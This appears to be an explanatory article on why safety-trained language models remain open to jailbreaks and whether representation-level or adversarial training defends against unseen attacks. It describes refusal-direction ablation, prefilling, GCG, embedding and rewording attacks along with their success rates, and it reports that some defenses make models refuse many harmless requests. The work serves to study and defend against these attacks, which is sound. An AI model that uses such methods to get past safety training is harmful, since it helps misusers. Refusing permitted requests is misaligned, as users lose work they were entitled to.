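# Why shaping a language model's representations might protect against attacks not seen in training

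## What is being trained, and what counts as an unseen attack?

Large language models continue text one piece at a time. Companies that offer them as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or a weapon, and users have been finding ways around that training since ChatGPT was first released. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a safety-trained model give harmful output it would otherwise refuse. Developers can defend against jailbreaks through adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs, or by shaping its representations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes. Circuit breakers, a family of defenses from 2024, are a prominent example of the second approach, and their advocates expect them to stop attacks absent from the training data. To judge that expectation, readers need to know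 what the representations are and what "attacks not seen in training" means, because the phrase can cover at least four different things.

### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its input embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes some information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector, so it works like a running total. The vector's value for a given token at a given layer is called the activation, or representation, and is written $h$.

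After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text, so its earlier output becomes part of the input for the next token, which matters a lot for jailbreaks. A prompt affects the output only through the activations.

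Single numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning. Researchers look instead for a direction, a line in activation space along which a concept appears to vary. The usual recipe, which *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) follows, is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, average them over prompts that it answers, and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{refused}}(h) - \text{mean}_{\text{answered}}(h)$$

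Let $\hat{r}$ be the same vector scaled to length 1. Adding a multiple of it, $h + \alpha\hat{r}$, pushes the model toward refusing. Ablation, $h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}$, removes only the part of $h$ that lies along $\hat{r}$. For example, in two dimensions with $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, ablation turns $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues ablated a direction associated with refusal at every layer and every token while chat models answered 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these instructions before the ablation, but afterward they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. This is fairly direct evidence that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it. However, the vector left after ablation may no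 longer be meaningful, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model produce nonsense. A careful experiment also ablates other directions for comparison. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that ablating random directions barely changed the model's tendency to refuse at any site.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations without changing them. In the simplest case, it compares a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ with a threshold. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained one linear probe and one small neural network to tell the activations of harmful responses from those of harmless text, and stopped the model as soon as a probe flagged a single token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations for harmful and harmless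 text separate much more cleanly at the tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the last token of the generated text.

A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Ablation tests whether the model does. A direction found by contrasting refused with answered prompts may not represent harmfulness, because the states that lead a model to decline (the refusal representation) could differ from the states that track whether a request is harmful (the harmfulness representation).

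### Refusal training and why it leaks

A pretrained model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it, first on example answers to imitate and then with preference methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on human ratings scores the language model's answers. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. These methods reward refusing harmful requests, among other behaviors. They all grade the output text, without specifying what the model's activations should be as it produces that text.

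Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards the model for following instructions and continuing text fluently as well as for safety, and an attacker can set these objectives against each other. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Although those models are no longer in use, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from this explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis but adds that the specific reasons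 for failure remain poorly understood.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a more mechanical account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took the base model, which had no safety training, and began its replies with the opening of a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. So a model can look safe even if it has learned little more than how to begin a refusal. When they compared the safety-trained and base models token by token on harmful answers, the models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

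The training data explain part of this. People do not naturally write examples in which an assistant gives half a harmful answer and then refuses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates such a case for the reward model to penalize. When someone else wrote the opening, attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of harmful tokens in it increased. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow in this sense, but it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim, so it is not new evidence about the newest models.

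### What the attacker can see and change

Attacks differ in the access they need. An attacker with only a chat window can send messages and read replies. Some programming interfaces also let the user write the first words of the model's answer. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how changes to the prompt would shift the output, and use them to search for an effective string of text. The same attacker can also change the input embeddings directly, or alter the network's activations while it runs.

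Zou and colleagues ran attacks of all these kinds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its ordinary refusal training:

| What the attacker controls | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request only | none | 12.4% |
| Chat messages | PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request | 18.7% |
| Start of the reply | prefilling | 84.9% |
| Text, with the help of gradients | GCG, which searches for a string to append | 44.5% |
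| Input embeddings | optimized embeddings | 80.4% |
| Internal activations | shifting refusal directions | 91.2% |

Each row is one attack in one configuration, so the figures do not rank the access levels themselves. Still, controlling a few words of the reply, which requires no access to the weights, was far more effective than a gradient search, much as we would expect from Qi and colleagues' account. Embedding attacks can use inputs that no typed text could produce. Zou and colleagues call this threat unrealistically strong and include it to represent the worst case.

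The levels also overlap, since an attacker can compute a string on an open model and then paste it into the chat window of a closed one. Chat access is stronger than the PAIR row suggests. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers a chat interface and up to 30 minutes per attempt. Over several turns of conversation, the testers reached attack success rates above 70% against defenses with reported rates in the single digits under automated, single-turn attacks. The set-ups differed, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the results.

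### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output, as scored by a stated judge. Most of the problems with ASR come from its reliance on that judge.

The common test is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which contains 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation, with 100 set aside for tuning and 410 for testing. The model under attack produces a reply of fixed length, and a fine-tuned language model classifies whether the reply shows the behavior or a clear attempt at it. Copyright cases get a separate check for the protected text. The fixed length matters because, with older scoring methods, the length of the reply alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. In the paper's first comparison, of 18 attack methods and 33 models, no attack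 worked against every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

Early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with human raters on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking for refusal phrases scored replies 0.484 too high on average, while the HarmBench classifier scored them 0.013 too high. Many of the replies counted as successes were vague or incoherent. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labeled data. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier agreed 88.3% of the time.

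*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results than Mu's. Checked against 6,642 human labels, four judges did little better than chance on the outputs of real attacks. But people labeled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the easy refusals and kept the cases most likely to fool a judge, which probably explains much of the difference from Mu's figures. Even so, false alarms can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw ASR had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

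Even a judge with a respectable accuracy can invent a difference between two models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate as

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% on one model, the reported ASR is 60%; with 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%. This bears directly on circuit breakers, which tend to make a model break off into gibberish, a kind of output that *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests may confuse judges further.

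The number of attempts can affect an attack's measured success rate more than any other factor. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One published attack drew that many samples per request, and its inventors compared it with a rival that got a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses to unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The published one-try figure for the same requests was 31%, though with a different judge and different settings. Li and colleagues' figure for human testers also allows for more than one tester per request.

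Requests also differ in how clearly they violate a policy and how specific they are. When Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities, they found one clear violation of the policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless prompts. A model that answers the harmless ones has not failed. Within HarmBench, requests that come with specific background material have clearly higher attack success rates than short generic ones.

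### Four kinds of "new"

Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and the training data include customers who pretend to work for the publisher. A customer who claims to be the proofreader is using a new prompt of a known attack type. Someone who gains control of the first words of the assistant's reply is using a new attack type. If a customer uses the old publisher story to get the solution to a crossword, the attack type is known but the category of harm is new, because the training never covered crosswords. Finally, an attacker who knows that the shop runs a spoiler probe can reword the question until the probe no longer flags it.

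Good results on one of these kinds of unseen attack are not evidence of good results on another. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG strings that were freshly generated throughout training. When Zou and colleagues tested that model, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time and PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time. Zou and colleagues also split their training data into six harm categories, trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each and tested it on the others. Protection was strong within the trained category, and elsewhere it depended largely on how similar the new category was to the trained one. They say they tested their probes only against attackers who did not know a probe was there, so those results don't cover attackers who know the defense.

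"Unseen" is best kept for an attack type that was absent from training and that nobody designed against the defense. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designed or tuned against the particular defense. Usage varies, and Wei and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker merely picks the next prompt based on earlier replies, which PAIR does against any model. Li and colleagues' testers fall in between, because they had no access to the internals of the defenses but had half an hour to find out what worked.

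## Why does training on attack examples leave other attacks open?

Adversarial training predates chatbots. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and they still describe it with the formula from that setting. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the objective as

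$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the training data $D$, $y$ is its correct output, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the output gets worse. $\delta$ is the attacker's change to $x$, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

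For each example, the training program solves the inner part of the formula first: it holds the weights fixed and searches $T(x)$ for the change that raises the loss most. With images, it usually takes a few steps along the gradient and moves the result back into the allowed set after each step. Then it holds that change fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the attacked input. The adjusted network has different weak points, so the program searches again in the next round.

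No change in $T(x)$ can produce a higher loss than the maximum, so if training makes the objective small, every attack confined to $T(x)$ does badly on average, including attacks that nobody wrote down. This holds only if the search comes close to the true maximum and the test inputs resemble the training data. The formula doesn't cover changes outside $T(x)$. Protection may still carry over to them, but only experiments can show whether it does.

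### Why the set is hard to define for language

For images, developers usually let $T(x)$ contain every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. A picture of a cat changed this way still shows a cat, so the correct answer stays the same. The single number $\epsilon$ sets the limits of the set, and developers can use gradients to search it for attacks because pixel values vary almost continuously. Even for images, though, the set leaves out many changes an attacker could make, such as rotating the picture.

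Text has no comparable measure of a small change. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker on a language model also doesn't have to preserve meaning. As Mazeika and colleagues point out, any input will do if it leads to harmful output, so the set of inputs an attacker can use has no boundary. They conclude that adversarial training makes an image classifier's output less sensitive to small changes in the input, but has to restrict what a language model can output.

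Training on attack examples also leaves other attacks open because a harmful request has many possible harmful answers, and making one of them unlikely doesn't rule out the others. An image classifier, by contrast, has only one correct label for each picture.

Developers therefore pick a part of the attacker's set that they can search. One choice is the rewordings that a paraphrasing model produces. Another is every string of $m$ tokens that could follow the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $m = 20$, there are about $10^{90}$ such strings, so developers can search even this narrow set only approximately. Suppose the bookshop from the previous section trains its assistant against every string that a customer could add after "How does the novel end?" A customer who asks which character is missing from the sequel is still outside the set, because that request doesn't begin with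 the original question.

### R2D2, a model trained against one attack

The best-known example of adversarial training on text is Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), the method Mazeika and colleagues used to train a model against GCG strings. They chose GCG, a gradient search, because it was the most effective attack they had against robust models. But GCG is slow, taking 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce a single string for a model with 7 billion parameters.

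To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests throughout training. In each of 500 rounds, it draws eight of them, improves their strings with five more GCG steps against the current weights, and then updates the model. Every 50 rounds it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied. The loss for an attacked request $x$ with harmful target reply $t$ is

$$L = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t\mid x)\big) \;-\; \log f_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{SFT}}$$

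The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply, and the second pushes it toward a fixed refusal. The third is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

Zou and colleagues compared the resulting model with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, which had only ordinary refusal training:

| Attack | ASR, refusal-trained Mistral | ASR, R2D2 |
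|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| GCG (the training attack) | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| Multilingual | 34.1% | 4.7% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 68.7% |

R2D2's protection extended beyond GCG. Success rates for AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks and multilingual attacks all fell by more than three quarters, although R2D2 never trained on them. But PAIR's success rate fell by only about a seventh and TAP-Transfer's by a fifth. Both attacks use a language model to reword requests, though TAP-Transfer reuses rewordings found against a different model. These rewordings read like ordinary language and have little in common with a GCG string. Mazeika and colleagues had also found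 the smallest gains against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested training on several diverse attacks.

The two models in the table differ in more than adversarial training. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral and received only supervised fine-tuning alongside its adversarial losses. Some of the difference in each row may therefore come from the rest of the training, and the large gap with no attack is a reason to suspect this. Mazeika and colleagues offer a closer comparison with Zephyr 7B, a chat model whose training code they reused, and transfer is uneven there too. On 200 short, self-contained requests, GCG's success rate was 90.5% against Zephyr and zero against R2D2. PAIR's success rate fell only from 70.0% to 57.5%, and that of TAP, run directly against each model, fell from 83.0% to 76.5%.

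R2D2 also learned something narrower than "refuse harmful requests." Without any attack, it complied with 1% of the short requests but 48% of those that came with specific background material. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused even to tell a story when ordered to but told one when asked politely, and that it responded to harmful requests in the same way. They attribute this to the training requests, most of which share one grammatical form. A model that relies partly on the form of a request will look robust on any test that keeps that form, which may be one reason why attacks that reword the request were so successful.

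### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the away and toward losses but replaced the search over strings. Their attack adds a small vector to the embedding of each token in the request, so the model receives $E(v_1)+\delta_1, \ldots, E(v_n)+\delta_n$, where $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of token $v_i$ and no $\delta_i$ is longer than $\epsilon$. Because embeddings are continuous, gradients can guide the search just as they do for pixels:

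$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^t)\big)$$

Each step makes the harmful reply $\hat{y}$ more likely. Ten steps are enough, so each attacked example takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. By the paper's count, the whole training needs at least 299 times less computation. This reduction in computation is still the usual argument for the approach, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives it as the reason researchers moved from prompts to embeddings.

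One version, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a loss on harmless conversations, as R2D2 does. The other, CAPO, is a form of preference optimization that penalizes drifting too far from the original model and needs no harmless data.

The method lies between training on attack prompts and training on internal activations. The developer still needs harmful requests but no attack strings, and the method perturbs vectors instead of text. It perturbs only the vectors that enter the network, while latent adversarial training applies the same idea to hidden layers. The set of inputs it searches is also an odd one for defending against typed attacks. Nobody could type most of the inputs in it, and a thorough rewording of a request replaces the tokens altogether and usually falls far outside it.

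Protection still carried over to text to a considerable extent. CAT improved the average robustness of every model tested, and for Gemma and Zephyr it helped against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The gain came from the perturbations, since a Gemma model fine-tuned with CAPO but without them became no more robust. Among variants of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. That correlation doesn't show how well the models resist rewording, though, and PAIR kept a high success rate against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral. With CAPO, Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main comparison, on a test of 40 requests.

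Theorists have started to explain why perturbing embeddings should help. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies linear transformers, a simplified kind of network, and derives a bound on how much attacks on the original input can harm them. The bound tightens as the perturbations in training get larger. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result from earlier work by Fu and colleagues, who found that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of that length. This protection extends beyond the training set, but only to longer attacks of the same kind.

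### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is a larger set. *MixAT* (2025) trains on requests that a language model has paraphrased using 40 persuasion strategies, an attack known as PAP, and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrases. In the notation above, the search covers a small ball around each paraphrase as well as around the original request. The paper also reports a stricter measure than the average ASR: the share of requests for which at least one of seven conditions, six attacks and the plain request, obtained harmful output. For Llama-3-8B the results were:

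| Training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 45.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Embeddings only (CAT) | 30.0% | 47.5% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

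Of the two simple methods, training on embeddings nearly stopped GCG but had no effect on PAIR, while training on paraphrases cut PAIR's success rate by two thirds but had no effect on GCG. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, training on paraphrases alone barely helped even against other rewording attacks such as PAIR, which still succeeded 92.5% of the time.

MixAT did far better than either, partly because it put one kind of attack on top of the other. A variant that only alternated between paraphrases and embedding perturbations had an at-least-one rate of 37.5% on Llama-3-8B. Repeating the inner search during training also helped, since the rate rose from 25% to 52.5% when the training program computed all attacks in advance on the original model.

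MixAT is the best evidence that adversarial training on inputs can generalize, and comparisons that include only R2D2 understate how well the approach works. MixAT did not train on TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN or human jailbreaks, yet all four nearly always failed, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, TAP and PAIR are similar to PAP, which MixAT did train on, because in all three a language model rewords the request. GCG is less similar, and it remained the main weakness on Llama-3-8B. Training on GCG itself, by adding its strings to a tenth of the examples, cut its success rate to 2.5% but made training almost eight times as long.

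MixAT also makes models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests used to test for excessive refusal, Llama-3-8B answered 98% before the training and 40% afterward. Zephyr fell less, from 98.8% to 74%. A model that refuses more of everything will have a lower ASR under every kind of attack, so some of the apparent generalization on Llama-3-8B may come from refusing more often overall.

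All the MixAT rates come from 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. A reported rate of 15% means six successes out of 40, for which a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%.

Success rates for the same attack also vary widely between papers. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time in Zou and colleagues' tests, 40% in Xhonneux and colleagues' and 7.5% in *MixAT*. The last two papers rank R2D2 and the CAT version of Zephyr in opposite order. These differences may arise because PAIR depends on which language model does the rewriting and how many tries it gets, or because R2D2 behaves differently with and without the standard markup for chat messages. In all three papers, though, some rewording attack works against R2D2. In *MixAT*'s tests, where PAIR usually failed, PAP succeeded 65% of the time.

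Zhang and colleagues kept the same attacks but changed how much each one counts in training. Their method, WARDEN, gives attacked example $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/\tau)$, where $L_i$ is its loss and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. Training therefore concentrates on the attacks that the model handles worst. If two examples have losses of 3 and 1, the first gets about 88% of the weight with $\tau = 1$ and 55% with $\tau = 10$. WARDEN lowered the average ASR of CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B, and that of MixAT from 3.1% to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B. One version of CAT with WARDEN reached an average ASR of zero on Llama-3-8B, but that model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

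These averages cover plain requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but no attacks in which a language model rewords the request for the particular target. The omission matters because in *MixAT*'s tests of CAT on Llama-3-8B, the average over the same four conditions was 3.1%, while the average over the rewording attacks PAP, TAP and PAIR was 49.2%. Reweighting is unlikely to close that gap by itself, because it can only shift emphasis among attacks the training program has already generated.

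## What happened when image classifiers met attacks they were not trained on?

Image classifier researchers faced this problem several years before anyone built R2D2 or MixAT. By 2019 they could train a classifier to withstand one attack fairly well, and several groups began to measure what happened when the attacker used a different one. Advocates of representation-level training for language models can cite the results as evidence that training against a list of attacks doesn't work, while skeptics can point to defenses that looked general until someone tested them harder. Dan Hendrycks and Zico Kolter, who each co-wrote one of the image papers below, are also among Zou and colleagues' co-authors.

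Most image attacks add a small number to each pixel value, and they differ in how the total change is measured. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $L_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes (ignoring signs), and the $L_2$ norm is the ordinary length of the vector of changes. Suppose one attacker changes 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, and another changes a single pixel by 1. Both changes have an $L_2$ norm of 1, but the first has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.01 and an $L_1$ norm of 100, while for the second both of those norms are 1. A classifier that resists small changes across the whole image may therefore still fail when a few pixels change a lot.

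### Six attacks held back for testing

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test made up of six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. One is a pixel attack limited in $L_1$. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or cover parts of it with fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The attacker optimizes each distortion against the classifier. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the direction and brightness of the flakes, and the optimized flakes are fainter than random ones but reduce the classifier's accuracy more.

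Some attacks are stronger than others, so raw accuracy under each would be hard to compare. Kang and colleagues divide it by what a specialist can achieve:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

The numerator adds up the accuracy of model $M$ under attack $A$ at six distortion sizes $\epsilon_k$. The denominator adds up the best accuracy that adversarial training on $A$ achieved at each of those sizes. A score of 50 therefore means that $M$ has half the total accuracy of models trained on $A$. Using six sizes matters because one model seemed to withstand mild warping but failed under stronger warping.

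They trained 48 models on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Some of the results were:

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Score against $L_\infty$ | Mean score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
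| $L_2$, size 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ (16) and $L_2$ (4800) | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Increasing the size of the $L_\infty$ changes used in training from 4 to 16 raised the score against $L_\infty$ by 17 points but lowered the score against the held-out attacks by almost five. A developer who tested only against $L_\infty$, as most did at the time, would have chosen the model that generalized worse. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation of training on $L_2$ alone and gained only 0.2 points.

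Kang and colleagues conclude that current defenses offer little robustness to unforeseen attacks, which is somewhat harsher than their results support. Training on $L_2$ more than tripled the mean score. It helped a lot against every held-out attack except fog, even against warping and snow, which have little in common with small pixel changes. However, the best models trained directly on each attack scored above 80 and often above 90. Adversarial training on a different attack gave a bit more than half of the available protection, and it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by ten points.

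Classifiers gained some protection without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a classifier on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised the mean score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images. Training a larger network on roughly a billion extra images helped less, raising its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

### Why resisting one attack can mean failing another

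Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether a single model could resist several attacks at once. They started with a case simple enough to settle by proof, with only two classes, A and B. Each input has one strong feature, which is usually $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, and many weak features, which are mostly noise but correlate slightly with the class.

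To put numbers on it, let there be 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+0.02$ for A or $-0.02$ for B. Their sum averages $+200$ or $-200$ with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. Now consider two attackers:

- An $L_\infty$ attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04. That is far too little to flip the strong feature, but it moves the sum of the weak ones by 400, from $+200$ to $-200$.
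- An $L_1$ attacker may make changes that add up to 2. That is enough to flip the strong feature, but it can move the sum of the weak ones only from 200 to 198.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the $L_\infty$ attack but fails against the $L_1$ attack, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help, because an input from A after the $L_\infty$ attack looks the same as an input from B after the $L_1$ attack. Both have a strong feature typical of A and weak features typical of B. Since they need different labels, every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for $L_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image.

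The proof doesn't show that real pictures must behave this way, and in experiments the trade-off was present but much milder. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained on $L_\infty$ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker could choose between $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ for each image, its accuracy fell to 16.4%. A model trained on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image reached 61.1%. A model trained only on $L_1$ attacks scored 66.2% against them, and without any trade-off a single model could have matched that against both, so resisting both attacks lowered accuracy by about five points.

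Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the search. Earlier methods ran each attack separately and then trained on the worst result or on all of them. Maini and colleagues instead build one attack that can switch types as it goes: at every step it tries a move of each type and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10, with somewhat larger changes than Tramèr and Boneh allowed, were:

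| Attack at test time | Trained on $L_\infty$ | Trained on $L_2$ | Trained on all three separately | Trained on the switching attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| $L_\infty$ | 50.7% | 28.3% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| $L_2$ | 57.3% | 61.6% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| $L_1$ | 16.0% | 46.6% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Worst of the three | 15.6% | 27.5% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Training with the switching attack lowers accuracy against $L_\infty$ by 2.7 points compared with the specialist and triples accuracy against the worst of the three attacks, but all three were used in training. Maini and colleagues did one small test of generalization on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they removed $L_2$ from the training, accuracy under a gradient-based $L_2$ attack fell by only 2%. They add that there is no principled reason to expect defenses to generalize this way, and $L_2$ was a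 favorable choice because it is in many respects intermediate between the two remaining norms. When Kang and colleagues trained models on both $L_\infty$ and warping attacks, none resisted warping as well as a model trained on moderate warping alone.

Training on each attack also doesn't guarantee robustness to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh took models trained on both $L_\infty$ changes and rotations and attacked them by applying a weaker version of each to the same image. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $L_\infty$ with $L_1$ did much less harm. This may help explain why MixAT worked better when it perturbed the embeddings of paraphrases than when it alternated between paraphrases and perturbations.

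### Measuring distance with a network's own features

If listing attacks fails, a developer can try to describe everything an attacker might do. For images, one candidate is the set of all changes that a person wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute this set exactly, but Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated it with a neural network. They pass a picture $x$ through an image classifier, collect the activations of its layers, rescale them so that large layers don't dominate, and join them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance between two pictures is then

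$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

This distance, called LPIPS, comes from earlier research on image similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people online to judge seven types of attack at several strengths, and found that LPIPS matched their judgments well across all of them. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), is ordinary adversarial training with a new limit on the attack. The program searches for the most damaging picture whose distance $d$ from the original is at most $\epsilon$.

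On ImageNet-100, the PAT model faced five attacks that it had not trained on: $L_\infty$ changes, $L_2$ changes, JPEG changes, warping and recoloring. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five. The PAT model reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for a model trained on $L_2$ changes and 0.5% for one trained on $L_\infty$ changes. PAT's lead is more impressive because each of the other two models had trained on one of the five attacks.

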